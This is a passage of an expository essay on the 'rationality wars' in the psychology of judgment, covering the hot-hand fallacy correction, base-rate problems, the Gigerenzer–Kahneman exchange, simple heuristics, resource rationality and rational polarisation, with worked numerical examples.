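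| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 3 | 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |

Psychologists call this difference the *description–experience gap*. People who read about a rare outcome tend to give it more weight than its probability warrants, while people who sample tend to give it less, mainly because they stop early. Participants typically drew about 15 times in all, seven or eight from each option. Someone who samples a 10 per cent chance seven times will miss it nearly half the time, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Both gambles are worth 3.2 on average, more than the sure 3, so experience led people towards the higher average payoff in one case and away from it in the other.

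Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig confirmed the gap in a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when people had seen the outcomes in almost their true proportions. So a person's attitude to a risk can depend on how they learned about it. This is a difficulty for the view that a rational person has a single, consistent set of preferences.

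What people learn from experience can also mislead them when an experimenter chooses unusual questions. Hertwig and Ortmann illustrate this with overconfidence, the tendency to be more certain of one's answers than their accuracy justifies. If someone has to say which of two Australian cities is larger and knows only that Canberra is the capital, they can use the rule of choosing the capital. Among the twenty largest cities, this rule gives the right answer in 14 of the 19 pairs that include Canberra, or 74 per cent. But if the experimenter asks only about the five pairs where Canberra is the smaller city, a person who is rightly 74 per cent confident in the rule will be wrong every time.

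Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested this explanation in 1991 with questions about pairs of German cities. On a random sample of pairs, participants answered 71.7 per cent correctly, with average confidence of 70.8 per cent. On general-knowledge questions selected in the usual way, they answered 52.9 per cent correctly, with confidence of 66.7 per cent. Peter Juslin and colleagues later compared 130 sets of data and found that overconfidence was large on selected questions and close to zero on representative ones, even after allowing for difficulty. The choice of questions matters less for hindsight bias, which is people's belief that they would have known an answer once they have learned it. Anders Winman found the bias on 42 per cent of selected questions and 29 per cent of representative ones.

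## Whether the right standard was applied

Researchers can make sound judgment look poor by choosing unusual questions or by scoring the answers against the wrong standard. Step 2 of the argument assumes that they used the right standard. Some critics accept the rules of probability but find mistakes in how researchers applied them. Others doubt that those rules are the right measure of good reasoning.

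### Coherence and correspondence

Suppose that it rains on 70 per cent of days like tomorrow. One forecaster puts the probability of rain at 10 per cent and of dry weather at 90 per cent. Her judgments are coherent, because they agree with each other, but they don't correspond to the facts. A colleague says 70 per cent for rain and 40 per cent for dry weather. His figures break a rule of probability by adding up to 110 per cent, but the first is exactly right and the second is only ten points too high. A psychologist testing for coherence would fault only him, although his forecasts would be more useful to someone planning a picnic.

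Coherence does have some bearing on accuracy. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules, some set that obeys them has a smaller sum of squared errors whatever happens. The colleague could lower both his figures by five points, to 65% and 35%. If it rains, his total squared error falls from 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. If it stays dry, it falls from 0.85 to 0.845. But the proof doesn't help the first forecaster, whose error is much larger and would show up only in the weather records.

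The choice of standard can also determine how capable people seem. Psychologists generally think that people are nearly optimal at planning movements, such as pressing a lift button, and much worse at decisions involving probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a 2013 study in which Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues had people point at targets on a touch screen, accept or reject answers to sums, and choose between gambles. Most of the gap between movement and decisions came from scoring them by different standards. People do well at both by the standard psychologists usually apply to movement, and badly at both by the standard they usually apply to decisions.

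### The hot hand

Most basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the *hot hand*, meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in 1985. They examined professional games, but defenders guard a successful shooter more closely, which can hide a streak. Their best evidence came from an experiment with 26 men and women from Cornell University's teams, most of whom took 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half. On average, the players made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent after three or more misses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gilovich and colleagues called the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and Kahneman repeated this conclusion in his 2011 book.

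Their test assumed that a player with no hot hand would do equally well, on average, after hits and after misses. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved this false in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*. They begin with three flips of a fair coin and ask what share of the flips right after a head are heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
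| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In six of the eight sequences, at least one flip follows a head. These six are equally likely, and the average share of heads among the flips that follow a head is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips that follow a head in the table are heads. The average is below a half because each sequence counts once, however many flips it contributes. So the two heads that follow heads in HHH together count only as much as the one tail that follows a head in HTT.

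A player's record is also a single sequence, so the same effect lowers the expected success rate after three hits and raises it after three misses. For a player who makes half of 100 shots and has no hot hand, the first rate minus the second should average about minus 8 percentage points. The 4-point difference that Gilovich and colleagues found was therefore about 12 points more than chance would produce. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures separately, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13 among the 25 players who had both kinds of streak. Thirteen points is about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16. Nineteen of the 25 players did better after hits. A test that compared each player's record with random reorderings of the same hits and misses, which avoids the bias, gave similar results.

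The correction had a similar effect in other data. In a replication with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, it changed the difference from minus 2 percentage points to about plus 18. In the NBA's three-point contest, the corrected difference was 8 percentage points across 33 players.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the calculation but found weaker evidence of a hot hand. In 2022 David Ritzwoller and Joseph Romano reanalysed the Cornell shots, allowing for the number of players tested, and found clear evidence of a departure from chance for only one player. They concluded that researchers would need far more data to measure the effect. Alon Daks and colleagues found little sign of a hot hand in a season of games played by three Golden State Warriors stars. In 2021 Robert Lantis and Erik Nesson reported that players in the three-point contest did have a hot hand, but only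 while they kept shooting from the same spot. This fits poorly with the large corrected effect at Cornell, where players had to move after every shot.

Fans can also be right that the hot hand exists but wrong about its size. In the 1985 study, fans estimated on average that a player who makes half his shots would make 61 per cent after a hit and 42 per cent after a miss, a difference of 19 points. The corrected Cornell figures show a difference of about 5 points between shots after two hits in a row and shots after two misses in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo call such figures conservative, because a hit or two is only a weak sign that a player is hot, but the fans were also judging from one hit or miss. The fans probably overestimated the effect, though the original study called their belief an illusion for a different reason.

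Nobody disputed the rules of probability, but Gilovich and colleagues applied them wrongly, as did two later teams that repeated the analysis. When Miller and Sanjurjo asked researchers and students what share of heads to expect after heads, nearly all said a half. A standard can therefore be correct in general while experts misjudge for decades what it implies in a particular case.

The same table suggests why people may expect tails to follow heads. A head followed by a tail occurs in four of the eight sequences, but a head followed by a head occurs in only three, because HHH contains two of the four cases of HH. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that people see only short sequences and remember only part of them, so patterns that end a run turn up more often in their experience. This helps explain the gambler's fallacy but doesn't justify it, because a fair coin is equally likely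 to land either way on the next flip.

### Probabilities of single events

Gigerenzer's main objection is that probability theory may give no answer to some of the questions, because statisticians disagree about what a probability is. *Frequentists* define it as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, so they give a probability of death only for a specified class, such as fifty-year-old men who own pubs in Bavaria. *Bayesians* define it as a degree of belief, which a person can have about a single event, and require degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability. Frequentists consider the probability that Linda is a bank teller meaningless, so in their view no answer about it can break the rules of probability.

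Gigerenzer argues that psychologists may use the Bayesian definition of probability themselves but shouldn't impose it on participants. If they do, he says, they would also have to find bias in the frequentists Richard von Mises and Jerzy Neyman, two of the leading probability theorists of the twentieth century.

Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) reply in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that if it really is meaningless to ask for the probability of a single event, a number is still the wrong answer, just as the sensible response to "Is Linda taller than?" is "Huh?" But people talk about the probability of single events all the time and evidently don't find it meaningless. If the participants had thought the question was nonsense, we should expect their answers to be more or less random, but most of them made the same mistake.

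Gigerenzer's objection also doesn't apply to the betting version of the Linda problem, where most students still chose the longer description. A bet on the longer description can win only if a bet on the shorter one would also win, however we define probability. His objection is stronger for problems that require a numerical probability, because the number may depend on which class of cases we compare the event with.

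### Small and large worlds

Gigerenzer's other objection, which he takes from Savage himself, is that expected utility theory has a limited scope. Savage thought it applied only in a *small world*, where a person knows every possible state of affairs and every consequence of every action. Gigerenzer quotes him as saying that it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory beyond that. Savage's examples of tasks too large for it were planning a picnic and playing chess.

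A problem can be too large in two ways. Sometimes people cannot list everything that might happen, as when they launch a new product or plan a war, so they have nothing to assign probabilities to. In a lottery, by contrast, they know the outcomes and the probabilities, and with a loaded die they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. In other problems everything is known but nobody can do the calculation. To find the shortest round trip through *n* towns by checking every route, a traveller would have to compare (*n* − 1)! ÷ 2 routes. That is 12 routes for five towns, 181,440 for ten, and more than the number of atoms in the universe for 61.

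Gigerenzer illustrates the difference with the economist Reinhard Selten, who analysed a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another in a series of towns. A price war in the last town would be pointless, because no later competitor is left to deter. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the town before it would deter nobody, and so on back to the first town. By this logic, the store should never fight. Selten proved this but said that in real life he would fight, to scare off the others.

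This is a serious objection to treating expected utility as the standard for every decision, but it doesn't excuse most of the laboratory errors. Wason's participants could see all four cards, the die in Tversky and Kahneman's betting problem had six known faces, and the disease problem stated every outcome and its probability. These are small worlds, and Savage said his theory applies to them. The objection is stronger against step 6, because someone who does badly in a small world may do well with other methods in a large one. Gigerenzer has tested some heuristics as methods for large worlds.

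### Which base rate

In the cab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in the 1970s, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests him under similar conditions, with equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs, and he is right 80 per cent of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

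Kahneman and Tversky's answer follows from Bayes' rule. In 0.15 × 0.80 = 12 per cent of cases the cab is Blue and the witness says so, and in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17 per cent it is Green and he wrongly says Blue. When he says Blue, the probability that the cab is Blue is therefore 12 ÷ (12 + 17), or 41 per cent. Several hundred people answered versions of the problem, and the most common answer was 80 per cent.

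The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1983 that using the base rate here would be the real fallacy. The problem gives the share of cabs in the city, but the calculation needs the share of cabs in accidents like this one. If Blue cabs have twice as many accidents per cab, the answer rises from 41 to 59 per cent, and if they have nearly six times as many, it rises to 80 per cent. Michael Birnbaum had already questioned the use of the witness's 80 per cent score, which came from a test in which half the cabs were Blue. The witness might judge differently if he knew that most of the city's cabs were Green.

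Levi is right that the problem has no single answer without a further assumption. But it is natural to assume that both companies have similar accident rates, and few people who answer 80 per cent are likely to have considered accident rates at all. Tversky and Kahneman also used a version that avoids his objection, in which the companies are the same size but Green cabs cause 85 per cent of the accidents. The median answer was then about 60 per cent. People took the base rate into account when it was clearly relevant to the accident, but still gave it less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

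### The exchange of 1996

In 1991 Gigerenzer published a critique titled "How to make cognitive illusions disappear". Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that his objection to single-event probabilities applied to only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article. The others included anchoring, which distorts estimates that anyone can check, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations.

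They also denied that the illusions disappear. In Gigerenzer's own version of the engineers and lawyers problem, participants drew the descriptions from an urn, but their answers for all six informative descriptions still differed from those given by Bayes' rule by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, in the direction that representativeness predicts. In a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned each time whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when participants later estimated how often each symptom indicated the rare disease, they answered as if both were equally common.

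Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position on single events "normative agnosticism", meaning that he refused to say whether judgments of their probability were right or wrong. They thought this was unreasonable even for someone who doubts that single events have exact probabilities. For example, a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would call denying this mistaken rather than meaningless.

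Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that Kahneman and Tversky had misdescribed him. He had not claimed that asking about frequencies removes every illusion, and he had tested models that predict when judgments of frequency will be accurate. He objected that they judged people by needlessly narrow standards and explained the results with heuristics too vague to test. Kahneman and Tversky had argued that a heuristic needs no exact definition, because researchers can compare people's rankings by fit with their rankings by probability, as in the Linda experiments. That method tests whether the two judgments agree, but it doesn't predict when people will stop judging by fit, which Gigerenzer wanted a theory to do.

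The article *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* concludes that Kahneman and Tversky's charge of agnosticism against Gigerenzer was unfair. On this reading, he accepted that judgments about single cases can have standards, and objected only that researchers took the standards for granted. This fits his statement that probabilities of single events have no meaning "for a frequentist", which describes the frequentist view without endorsing it. Kahneman and Tversky had some excuse, however, since the title of his 1991 critique suggested that the illusions could be made to disappear.

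The experiments support Kahneman and Tversky's claim that base-rate neglect shrinks but usually doesn't disappear when people draw the cases themselves. Gigerenzer was right that researchers have to argue for the standard they apply, as the cab problem shows. But this doesn't mean that no standard can be justified, and for the Linda problem the argument is short.

### Whether the two sides disagree

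Samuels and colleagues, who named the dispute the "rationality wars", argue that it is largely an illusion. They place Gigerenzer on the same side as evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby. They separate each side's central claims from its rhetoric, such as the suggestion that humans are "probability-blind" or that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality". They then consider four standards the two sides might be using and ask what each side says about people's reasoning by each standard.

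| Standard | Kahneman and Tversky's side | Gigerenzer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of logic and probability | People often break them, but not always | People often follow them, but not always |
| Accuracy with the information people now meet | Some ways of reasoning are inaccurate | Some ways of reasoning are accurate |
| Accuracy with the information the mind evolved to handle | No position | Accurate |
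| The best possible, given the mind's limits | No objection | Some ways of reasoning reach it |

None of these pairs of claims conflict. The most persuasive argument concerns the first row. Gigerenzer teaches doctors to restate probabilities as frequencies to improve their reasoning, and he measures the improvement by Bayes' rule. He could not improve their answers unless something was wrong with the original ones.

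The two sides agree partly because their claims are vague. If one holds that people are often wrong and the other that they are often right, both could be correct whether people err in a tenth of their judgments or nine tenths. In the third row, one side has made no claim. Samuels and colleagues also admit that the two sides still disagree about what a probability is and how probability theory applies to particular problems. These disagreements affect how many errors are counted, because an answer that breaks one side's rule may be acceptable to the other.

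Gigerenzer replies that they "missed the very point". In his view the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning, so it is no use asking how much of it people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the disagreement substantive. The argument about doctors does not refute him, because he accepts Bayes' rule where the past is a reliable guide to the future, as it is for a well-studied medical test. He denies that it is the standard everywhere. Kahneman did not make coherence the measure of a good life. The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests on the small, well-defined problems that make up most of the experiments. They differ more over what those problems show about the rest of life.

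### When standards conflict

Pluralists hold that psychologists who study errors and psychologists who study adaptation have developed different concepts of rationality for different purposes, and that each concept is sound within its own field. Some use the Spanish philosopher Gustavo Bueno's distinction between concepts, which belong to a particular science, and ideas, such as rationality or freedom, which no single science can define. On the pluralist view, it is a mistake to use one field's concept to refute another's. In practice, a government that wants people to save for retirement could combine approaches by enrolling them automatically because they tend to put things off, teaching them a simple rule such as saving 15 per cent of their pay, and rewarding them by matching their contributions.

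This works when every standard recommends the same thing. It is less useful when they conflict over a single decision. Suppose a civil court must decide whether the Blue company's cab more probably than not caused the accident. The company wins if the probability is 41 per cent and loses if it is 80 per cent. The judge can't rule that both answers are sound within their own frameworks, but can ask for the companies' accident records and have the witness tested with the city's actual mix of cabs. The two calculations conflict because facts are missing, and they should agree once the court has them.

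Other conflicts depend on what a person is trying to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of detecting credit card fraud. If 30 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, a bank that approves every payment is right 97 per cent of the time but catches no fraud. A second method might catch 25 of the 30 frauds but also flag 50 honest payments, making it right 94.5 per cent of the time. The second method is better if missing a fraud is much worse than delaying an honest customer. So a researcher who chooses correspondence as the standard still has to say how much each kind of error matters.

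Facts and practical drawbacks do not settle every conflict. In the disease problem, no fact shows how much risk people should take with 600 lives, so correspondence can't determine the right choice. Coherence requires only that people make the same choice under both descriptions, so someone who wants to remove the inconsistency can settle on either option. If someone sees the inconsistency and is content to leave it, pluralism gives no basis for judging whether this is a mistake. To decide, we would need an argument that people ought to be consistent even when they don't mind being inconsistent. One obvious argument is that inconsistency might harm them.

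## Simple rules and limited time

To obey expected utility theory in full, a person would have to know everything that follows from what they believe. Savage saw that this could be absurd. In a passage from the 1960s that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the person could win. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking, but he suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

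Thinking takes time and effort, so someone who departs from a rule of logic or probability may be acting sensibly. Psychologists have developed this idea into two defences of everyday reasoning. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules often predict better than elaborate ones, even when time and effort are unlimited. Others accept that quick methods are less accurate, but argue that people balance accuracy against time about as well as they can.

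### Simon and the good-enough option

Both defences go back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In 1955 he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" of the textbooks with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power living creatures have in their environments. He later called this *bounded rationality*.

Simon's best-known rule is *satisficing*, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Suppose someone looking for a flat scores each one out of 100. Every score is equally likely, and each viewing takes two points' worth of time and trouble.

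| Takes the first flat scoring at least | Average number of viewings | Average score | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

With these numbers, 80 is the best standard to set. Someone who insists on 95 ends up with a better flat but is worse off overall.

We can work out the best standard only because the example states how the scores are spread and what a viewing costs. Real flat-hunters seldom know either, so they have to raise or lower their standard as they search. Gigerenzer's group therefore studies which simple rules do well in which environments, rather than looking for the best possible rule. Psychologists who take into account the time and effort that thinking takes do look for the best rule, and then check whether people use it.

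### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules with a formula from statistics. Suppose a method learns from a sample of cases and then predicts new ones. Its average squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* here means the gap between the truth and the method's average answer over many possible samples, not breaking a rule of logic. *Variance* is how much the answer changes from one sample to the next. *Noise* is the variation that no method can predict.

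Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 10 degrees. One method always estimates 8 degrees, whatever data it receives. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its squared bias plus its variance is 4. Another method is right on average, but its estimates have a variance of 9, so they are typically off by about three degrees. Its bias is 0, so the same sum is 9. The biased method is more accurate because it ignores data that would mislead it.

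Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict the temperatures on the other days. More flexible curves fitted the samples better. But a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) made the best predictions, because the most flexible ones also fitted random variation in the sample.

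A person who predicts from a few past cases has the same problem. One rule that deals with it is *take-the-best*. Someone using it to judge which of two German cities is larger checks clues, such as whether a city has hosted a major exposition or has a football team in the top league, from most to least reliable. The person chooses a city as soon as one clue favours it and ignores the remaining clues.

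In the late 1990s Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, ten of them from a textbook on regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many clues at once. Regression fitted the data it had learned from better than take-the-best did, but take-the-best was more accurate on average on new cases, using 2.4 clues per decision to regression's 7.7. Counting the clues for each side, without weighting them, also beat regression. Henry Brighton later compared take-the-best with a neural network and other learning programs on the German cities, and take-the-best again made better predictions.

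Take-the-best did worse than a more laborious version, which re-ranks the remaining clues after each one, when Gigerenzer and Brighton tested them in an artificial environment with unrelated clues. Take-the-best does well when one clue outweighs all the less reliable ones together. If four clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never overturn the first. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, report that Özgür Şimşek found this pattern and two related ones to be very common in 51 real data sets. In the median set, a rule that stops at the first useful clue did as well as regression in about 90 per cent of cases.

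However, ordinary regression is a fairly weak benchmark when data are scarce. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and simple counting are extreme cases of a Bayesian form of regression that starts with strong assumptions about the weights. Simplifying helped, but the most accurate predictions usually came from methods between the extremes, which gave some information less weight without discarding it.

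The argument also covers only part of the evidence for irrationality, because it applies only when people have to learn from a limited number of uncertain cases. In the Linda problem there is nothing to learn from a sample, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller in any environment. The formula therefore doesn't justify ranking "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller."

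### Knowing fewer cities and getting more right

Take-the-best begins with an even simpler rule, the *recognition heuristic*. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities infers that it is the larger one. The rule works because newspapers and conversations mention large cities more often than small ones. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer derived from this rule that a person who recognises fewer cities can make more correct comparisons.

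Suppose a test includes every possible pair of *N* cities, and a person recognises *n* of them. When they recognise one city in a pair, they use the heuristic and are right with probability *a*. When they recognise both, they rely on whatever else they know and are right with probability *b*. When they recognise neither, they guess. The share of correct answers is

[*n*(*N* − *n*) × *a* + ½(*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1) × ½ + ½*n*(*n* − 1) × *b*] ÷ ½*N*(*N* − 1)

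Suppose there are *N* = 100 cities, and people answer correctly with probability *a* = 0.8 when they recognise exactly one city in a pair and *b* = 0.6 when they recognise both. Someone who recognises 50 cities faces 4,950 pairs. On average, they get 2,000 right of the 2,500 pairs in which they recognise exactly one city, 612.5 of the 1,225 in which they recognise neither, and 735 of the 1,225 in which they recognise both. The total is 3,347.5 correct answers, or about 68 per cent. Someone who recognises all 100 cities can never use the heuristic and gets 60 per cent.

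| Cities recognised | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 62% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 75 | 67% |
| 100 | 60% |

Knowing less can lead to more correct choices in this way whenever *a* is greater than *b*, provided that neither changes as the person learns more names. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, points to this condition in asking when the effect occurs in the real world. Both figures may well change as people learn the names of smaller and smaller cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer checked this with a computer program that learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those that American students knew best. The effect persisted even when the program had two reliable facts about every city, as it made fewer correct choices when it knew all 83 names than when it knew 23. With nine facts about each city, the effect almost vanished.

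Goldstein and Gigerenzer also asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did every German, although only about half of them had heard of San Antonio. These groups were tiny. In a more careful test, 22 students in Chicago compared pairs of large German cities. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average, and every student did so at least 73 per cent of the time.

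These results don't show that people judge by recognition alone. Oppenheimer (2003) objected that someone who recognises Berlin usually also knows that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so nearly any theory would predict the same choice. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had claimed that once a person recognises only one of the two objects, no other knowledge about it matters. But when Oppenheimer asked students to compare invented foreign-sounding cities with real towns they knew to be small, they usually judged the invented city to be larger. Gigerenzer later replied that the rule applies only when people have to infer a city's size, not when they already know that a town is small. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves a much weaker claim, that people rely on recognition when they know little else.

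People are similarly selective about when they use take-the-best. In experiments from 2000 onwards, Arndt Bröder found that more people stopped at the first useful clue when they had to pay for each one, and that many weighed all the clues when they were free. Ben Newell and David Shanks found that even when clues cost money, many people bought more than the rule requires. So people seem to take some account of what information costs.

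### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make that cost part of the normative standard. Of all the methods a mind is able to carry out, a person should use the one that gives the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking

They call this *resource rationality*. The idea comes from computer scientists who design programs for machines with limited speed and memory. A program is *bounded-optimal* for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Unlike perfect consistency, this standard is always achievable, because it compares only available methods.

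Choosing the best method also takes thought, and deciding how to make that choice takes more. Defenders of resource rationality usually answer that evolution and experience have already mostly settled which methods to use, so people do not have to work this out on the spot. That is plausible for problems people meet often, but less so for a written puzzle they see only once.

The standard for rational reasoning also depends on whose time and losses count. A surveyor who values a house hastily saves her own time, but the buyer bears the loss if she gets it wrong. Haste may be the best use of her time even if it makes the valuation worse. Showing that a person's reasoning makes good use of their own time therefore does little to show that other people should rely on it.

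### Anchoring

Anchoring is the most fully developed example of resource rationality. In the original 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

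Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given and adjust it, but stop too soon. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) argue that stopping early can be the best policy. In their model, a person makes a series of small random changes to an estimate, keeping those that fit what they know. If they continued indefinitely, the starting number would no longer matter. But each change takes time, and the benefits shrink as the estimate improves. A person should stop when the expected benefit of another change no longer justifies the time it takes, even though the estimate is still biased towards the starting number.

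In a simplified example, a person starts from an anchor 40 points above the estimate that their knowledge supports. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap, so the first reduces the error by 20 points, the second by 10, and the next three by 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

| Cost of each adjustment | Adjustments worth making | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |

Someone whose time is worth more should therefore show a larger anchoring bias.

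*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) reviews earlier experiments that broadly fit this account. People adjust less when they are under time pressure, distracted or have been drinking. People who know more about a subject show less bias. Payments for accuracy make people adjust more when they came up with the starting number themselves, as Americans do when they start from 212 °F to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Payments have usually had little effect when the experimenter supplied the number. In 2010 Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson reported that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of starting number as long as people know in which direction to adjust. This also fits the account, because more thought helps little when people don't know whether the answer is higher or lower.

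These results were known before the model, however, so it could have been built to match them. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) then tested it in two new experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether or not they had chosen the starting number themselves.

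The model justifies stopping early, but not starting from a number produced by a wheel of fortune. Lieder suggests that in ordinary life, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below some number is probably hinting at the answer, so the number is a sensible place to start. Defenders make the same argument from conversation about framing. It doesn't apply when participants have just watched a wheel produce the number at random. A person with limited time would do better to start from their own rough guess, which takes only a moment.

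### Overconfidence

Psychologists measure overconfidence by comparing people's average confidence with the share of their answers that are right. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, argues in "Being Rational and Being Wrong" (2023) that a mismatch need not mean that people are irrational. Researchers who use these tests assume that if people's confidence is reasonable, 70 per cent of the answers they are 70 per cent sure of will be correct. That is true on average over all the questions they might face, but it may be false for a particular set of questions, and researchers often have independent reason to expect that.

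Someone who is rightly 70 per cent confident in each of ten separate answers will still get five or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time. Such people will therefore look overconfident if a researcher picks out the tests on which they scored badly, and too cautious if the researcher picks out those on which they scored well. Psychologists find this pattern, which they call the hard–easy effect. Dorst concludes that they should work out how far a rational person's confidence would differ from her accuracy on a given test, and compare the gap they observe with that figure. This generalises the point about the Australian cities, where a sensible rule failed on a selected set of questions.

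The narrowness of people's ranges is harder to explain. Around 1970 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true values of various quantities. About 40 per cent of the true values fell outside, instead of 2 per cent. Difficult questions might explain a miss rate of 5 or 10 per cent, but hardly one of 40 per cent. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson suggested in 2007 that people judge the spread of a quantity from the few examples they remember, and a small sample usually has a smaller spread than the whole population. Limited memory would then explain the error, but people who knew this about small samples could allow for it by giving wider ranges.

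### Polarisation and confirmation bias

In "Rational Polarization" (2023), Dorst applies a similar defence to people whose opinions move apart in predictable directions. This should not happen to ordinary Bayesians, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Dorst argues that this rule fails when people cannot be sure how to respond to their evidence.

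His main example is looking for a word that fits a string of letters and blanks. Suppose half of the strings have a solution, and a person finds it half the time when there is one. In one case in four, they find the word and become certain. In the other three, they find nothing, but one third of those strings do have a solution, so someone who knew exactly how good they were at the task would now put the probability at ⅓. Their average over all cases would be ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, the same as before they looked. But a person who finds nothing can't easily tell whether the string has no solution or they have overlooked it. If they drop only to 45 per cent, their average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.45, or about 59 per cent, so their confidence that there is a word tends to rise.

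Yet looking made them more accurate. Someone who never looks and says 50 per cent has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.18 for someone who looks. So people can become more accurate with each search and still drift in one direction if they keep searching for the same kind of thing. In Dorst's experiment, a coin toss decided whether a string had a solution. Heads meant that it did for one group, and tails meant that it did for the other. After looking at the strings, the groups had diverged in their confidence that the coin had landed heads.

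Dorst thinks that political opinions can diverge in the same way. A person who reads a study that challenges their view searches it for flaws. If they find one, they know what to conclude, but if they find none, they may have missed one. The argument depends on whether people can learn how much a failed search should count. In the example, a person who moved to 1/3 after a failed search would lower the error a little further, to 0.17, and would not drift. With practice and feedback on word puzzles, many people could probably learn to do this. The uncertainty is harder to remove in politics, where people seldom find out what they overlooked.

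Dorst's argument concerns how people examine evidence, but confirmation bias also affects which evidence they look for. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) imagine someone choosing a newspaper to find out whether energy prices will rise. They use the mathematics of quantum probability to define a range of newspapers, from neutral to leaning towards either answer, and calculate which one makes a wrong conclusion least likely. The stronger the person's existing belief, the more the best newspaper leans towards it.

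With the settings in their main example, someone who is 80 per cent sure that prices will rise gains nothing from the neutral newspaper, which is right 69 per cent of the time. If it forecasts a fall, their confidence drops to 64 per cent, and they still conclude that prices will rise. The best newspaper for them forecasts a rise 99 per cent of the time when prices will rise and 77 per cent of the time when they won't. Its forecast usually matches what they already think, but when it forecasts a fall, their confidence drops to 16 per cent and they change their mind. Reading it reduces their chance of being wrong from 20 per cent to 16 per cent.

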